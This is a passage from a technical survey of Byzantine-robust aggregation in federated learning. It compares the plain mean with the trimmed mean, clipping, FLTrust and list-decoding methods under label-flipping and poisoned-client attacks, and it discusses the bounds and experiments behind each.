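where $\xi$ is the largest distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest mean. So if label changes move a gradient no further than ordinary differences between clients do, the plain mean is as good as any rule can be, apart from constant factors.

This limit agrees with the earlier one, even though it has $\delta^2$ in place of $\delta$, because $\xi$ measures the most unusual client while $G^2$ is an average over all of them. For example, if a small share $\delta$ of the honest clients send 1 and the rest send 0, $\xi^2$ is about 1 and $G^2$ is about $\delta$, so both limits are about $\delta^2$.

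Peng and colleagues compare the errors proved for each rule when clients' data differ so much that $A$ and $\xi$ are of similar size. The error is of order $\delta^2\xi^2$ for the plain mean, $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ for the trimmed mean and $\delta\xi^2$ for centered clipping. When two-fifths of the clients are poisoned, the trimmed mean's expression is 25 times the plain mean's. These comparisons leave out constants, so they don't predict actual accuracies.

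The result doesn't contradict Lemma 1, which requires a client that can scale its message without limit. False labels can't produce an arbitrary vector. In softmax regression, the gradient for one example is the feature vector multiplied by the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label. Changing the label therefore changes the gradient by exactly $\sqrt2$ times the length of the feature vector, whatever the model is. A client with entirely false labels can shift the average of ten clients by at most 14% of the average length of its feature vectors.

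The limit holds only if the attacker does not change the features. If it could multiply its inputs by 1,000, its gradient could become about 1,000 times as long, so the server would need some way to enforce a normal range. For neural networks, Peng and colleagues show only by experiment that false labels have a bounded effect.

The experiments used ten clients, one of them poisoned, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. When each client held a single class, the plain mean was the most accurate rule in every test, although the poisoned client still did some harm. The trimmed mean failed on neural networks in this setting. It discards the largest value of each parameter, which may come from the only client with examples of the relevant class. When the clients had similar data, the plain mean lost its advantage, and with softmax regression it was clearly worse than the robust rules.

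Other tests give mixed support. When a quarter of the clients flipped their labels and the CIFAR-10 data differed between clients, the plain mean was the best rule in the FedSGD experiments by Li and colleagues. With FedAvg on MNIST data that differed between clients, however, it reached 87.0% accuracy, while the trimmed mean reached 93.0%. *Dynamic Meta-Layer Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2026), which proposes its own rule, reports 81.2% accuracy on MNIST for plain averaging and 70.9% for the geometric median when nearly half of the clients were attackers.

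Shejwalkar and colleagues made a different case for the mean in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022). As Li and colleagues summarise it, attackers usually control only a tiny share of the clients in a real federation, perhaps 0.01%, because controlling a noticeable share would require hacking many devices at once. A share that small has very little effect on the model. Peng and colleagues consider the argument limited because it has no theory behind it and covers only very small shares of attackers.

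Lemma 1 still applies when the share of compromised clients is small, though. Suppose 100 of a million phones are compromised and the server samples 1,000 phones per round. About one round in ten then includes at least one compromised phone, which can replace the whole model if nothing limits the length of updates. The argument from a small share therefore holds only if each message is also limited, for example because the server clips updates or because the attacker can change only data.

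The *MPAF* paper disputes the assumption that attackers control only a small share of clients, because they can add fake clients with simulators or hijacked devices instead of hacking real users. An attacker would need about 111,000 fake clients to make up a tenth of a federation with a million honest phones.

The choice between the mean and a robust rule therefore depends on what attackers can do. If the operator controls the client software and is worried about bad labels, and the clients' datasets are very different from one another, the mean is a reasonable choice. If a client can send any update, even one attacker rules out the mean.

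### When most clients are Byzantine

LiD-FL, a method presented at AAAI 2025, avoids the breakdown limit of one half because the server keeps a list of models instead of one. In the earlier example where five clients send 0 and five send 1,000,000, a list of both values contains the right answer, but the server has no way to identify it. Someone with reliable data still has to choose, such as a client that tests each model on its own records.

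Other methods give the server a small trusted dataset. In FLTrust, a 2021 method described by Li and colleagues, the server computes an update on its own data and measures the angle between it and each client's update. The server weights each client by the cosine of that angle, or by zero if the cosine is negative. A reversed update therefore has no influence, even if 90% of the clients send one. Sageflow tests each client's model on public data and discards models whose predictions are too uncertain.

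These methods depend on how well the trusted data represent all the clients. If the server's records include no patients with a rare disease, the only hospital that treats it may send an update almost at right angles to the server's update, and so get a weight close to zero.
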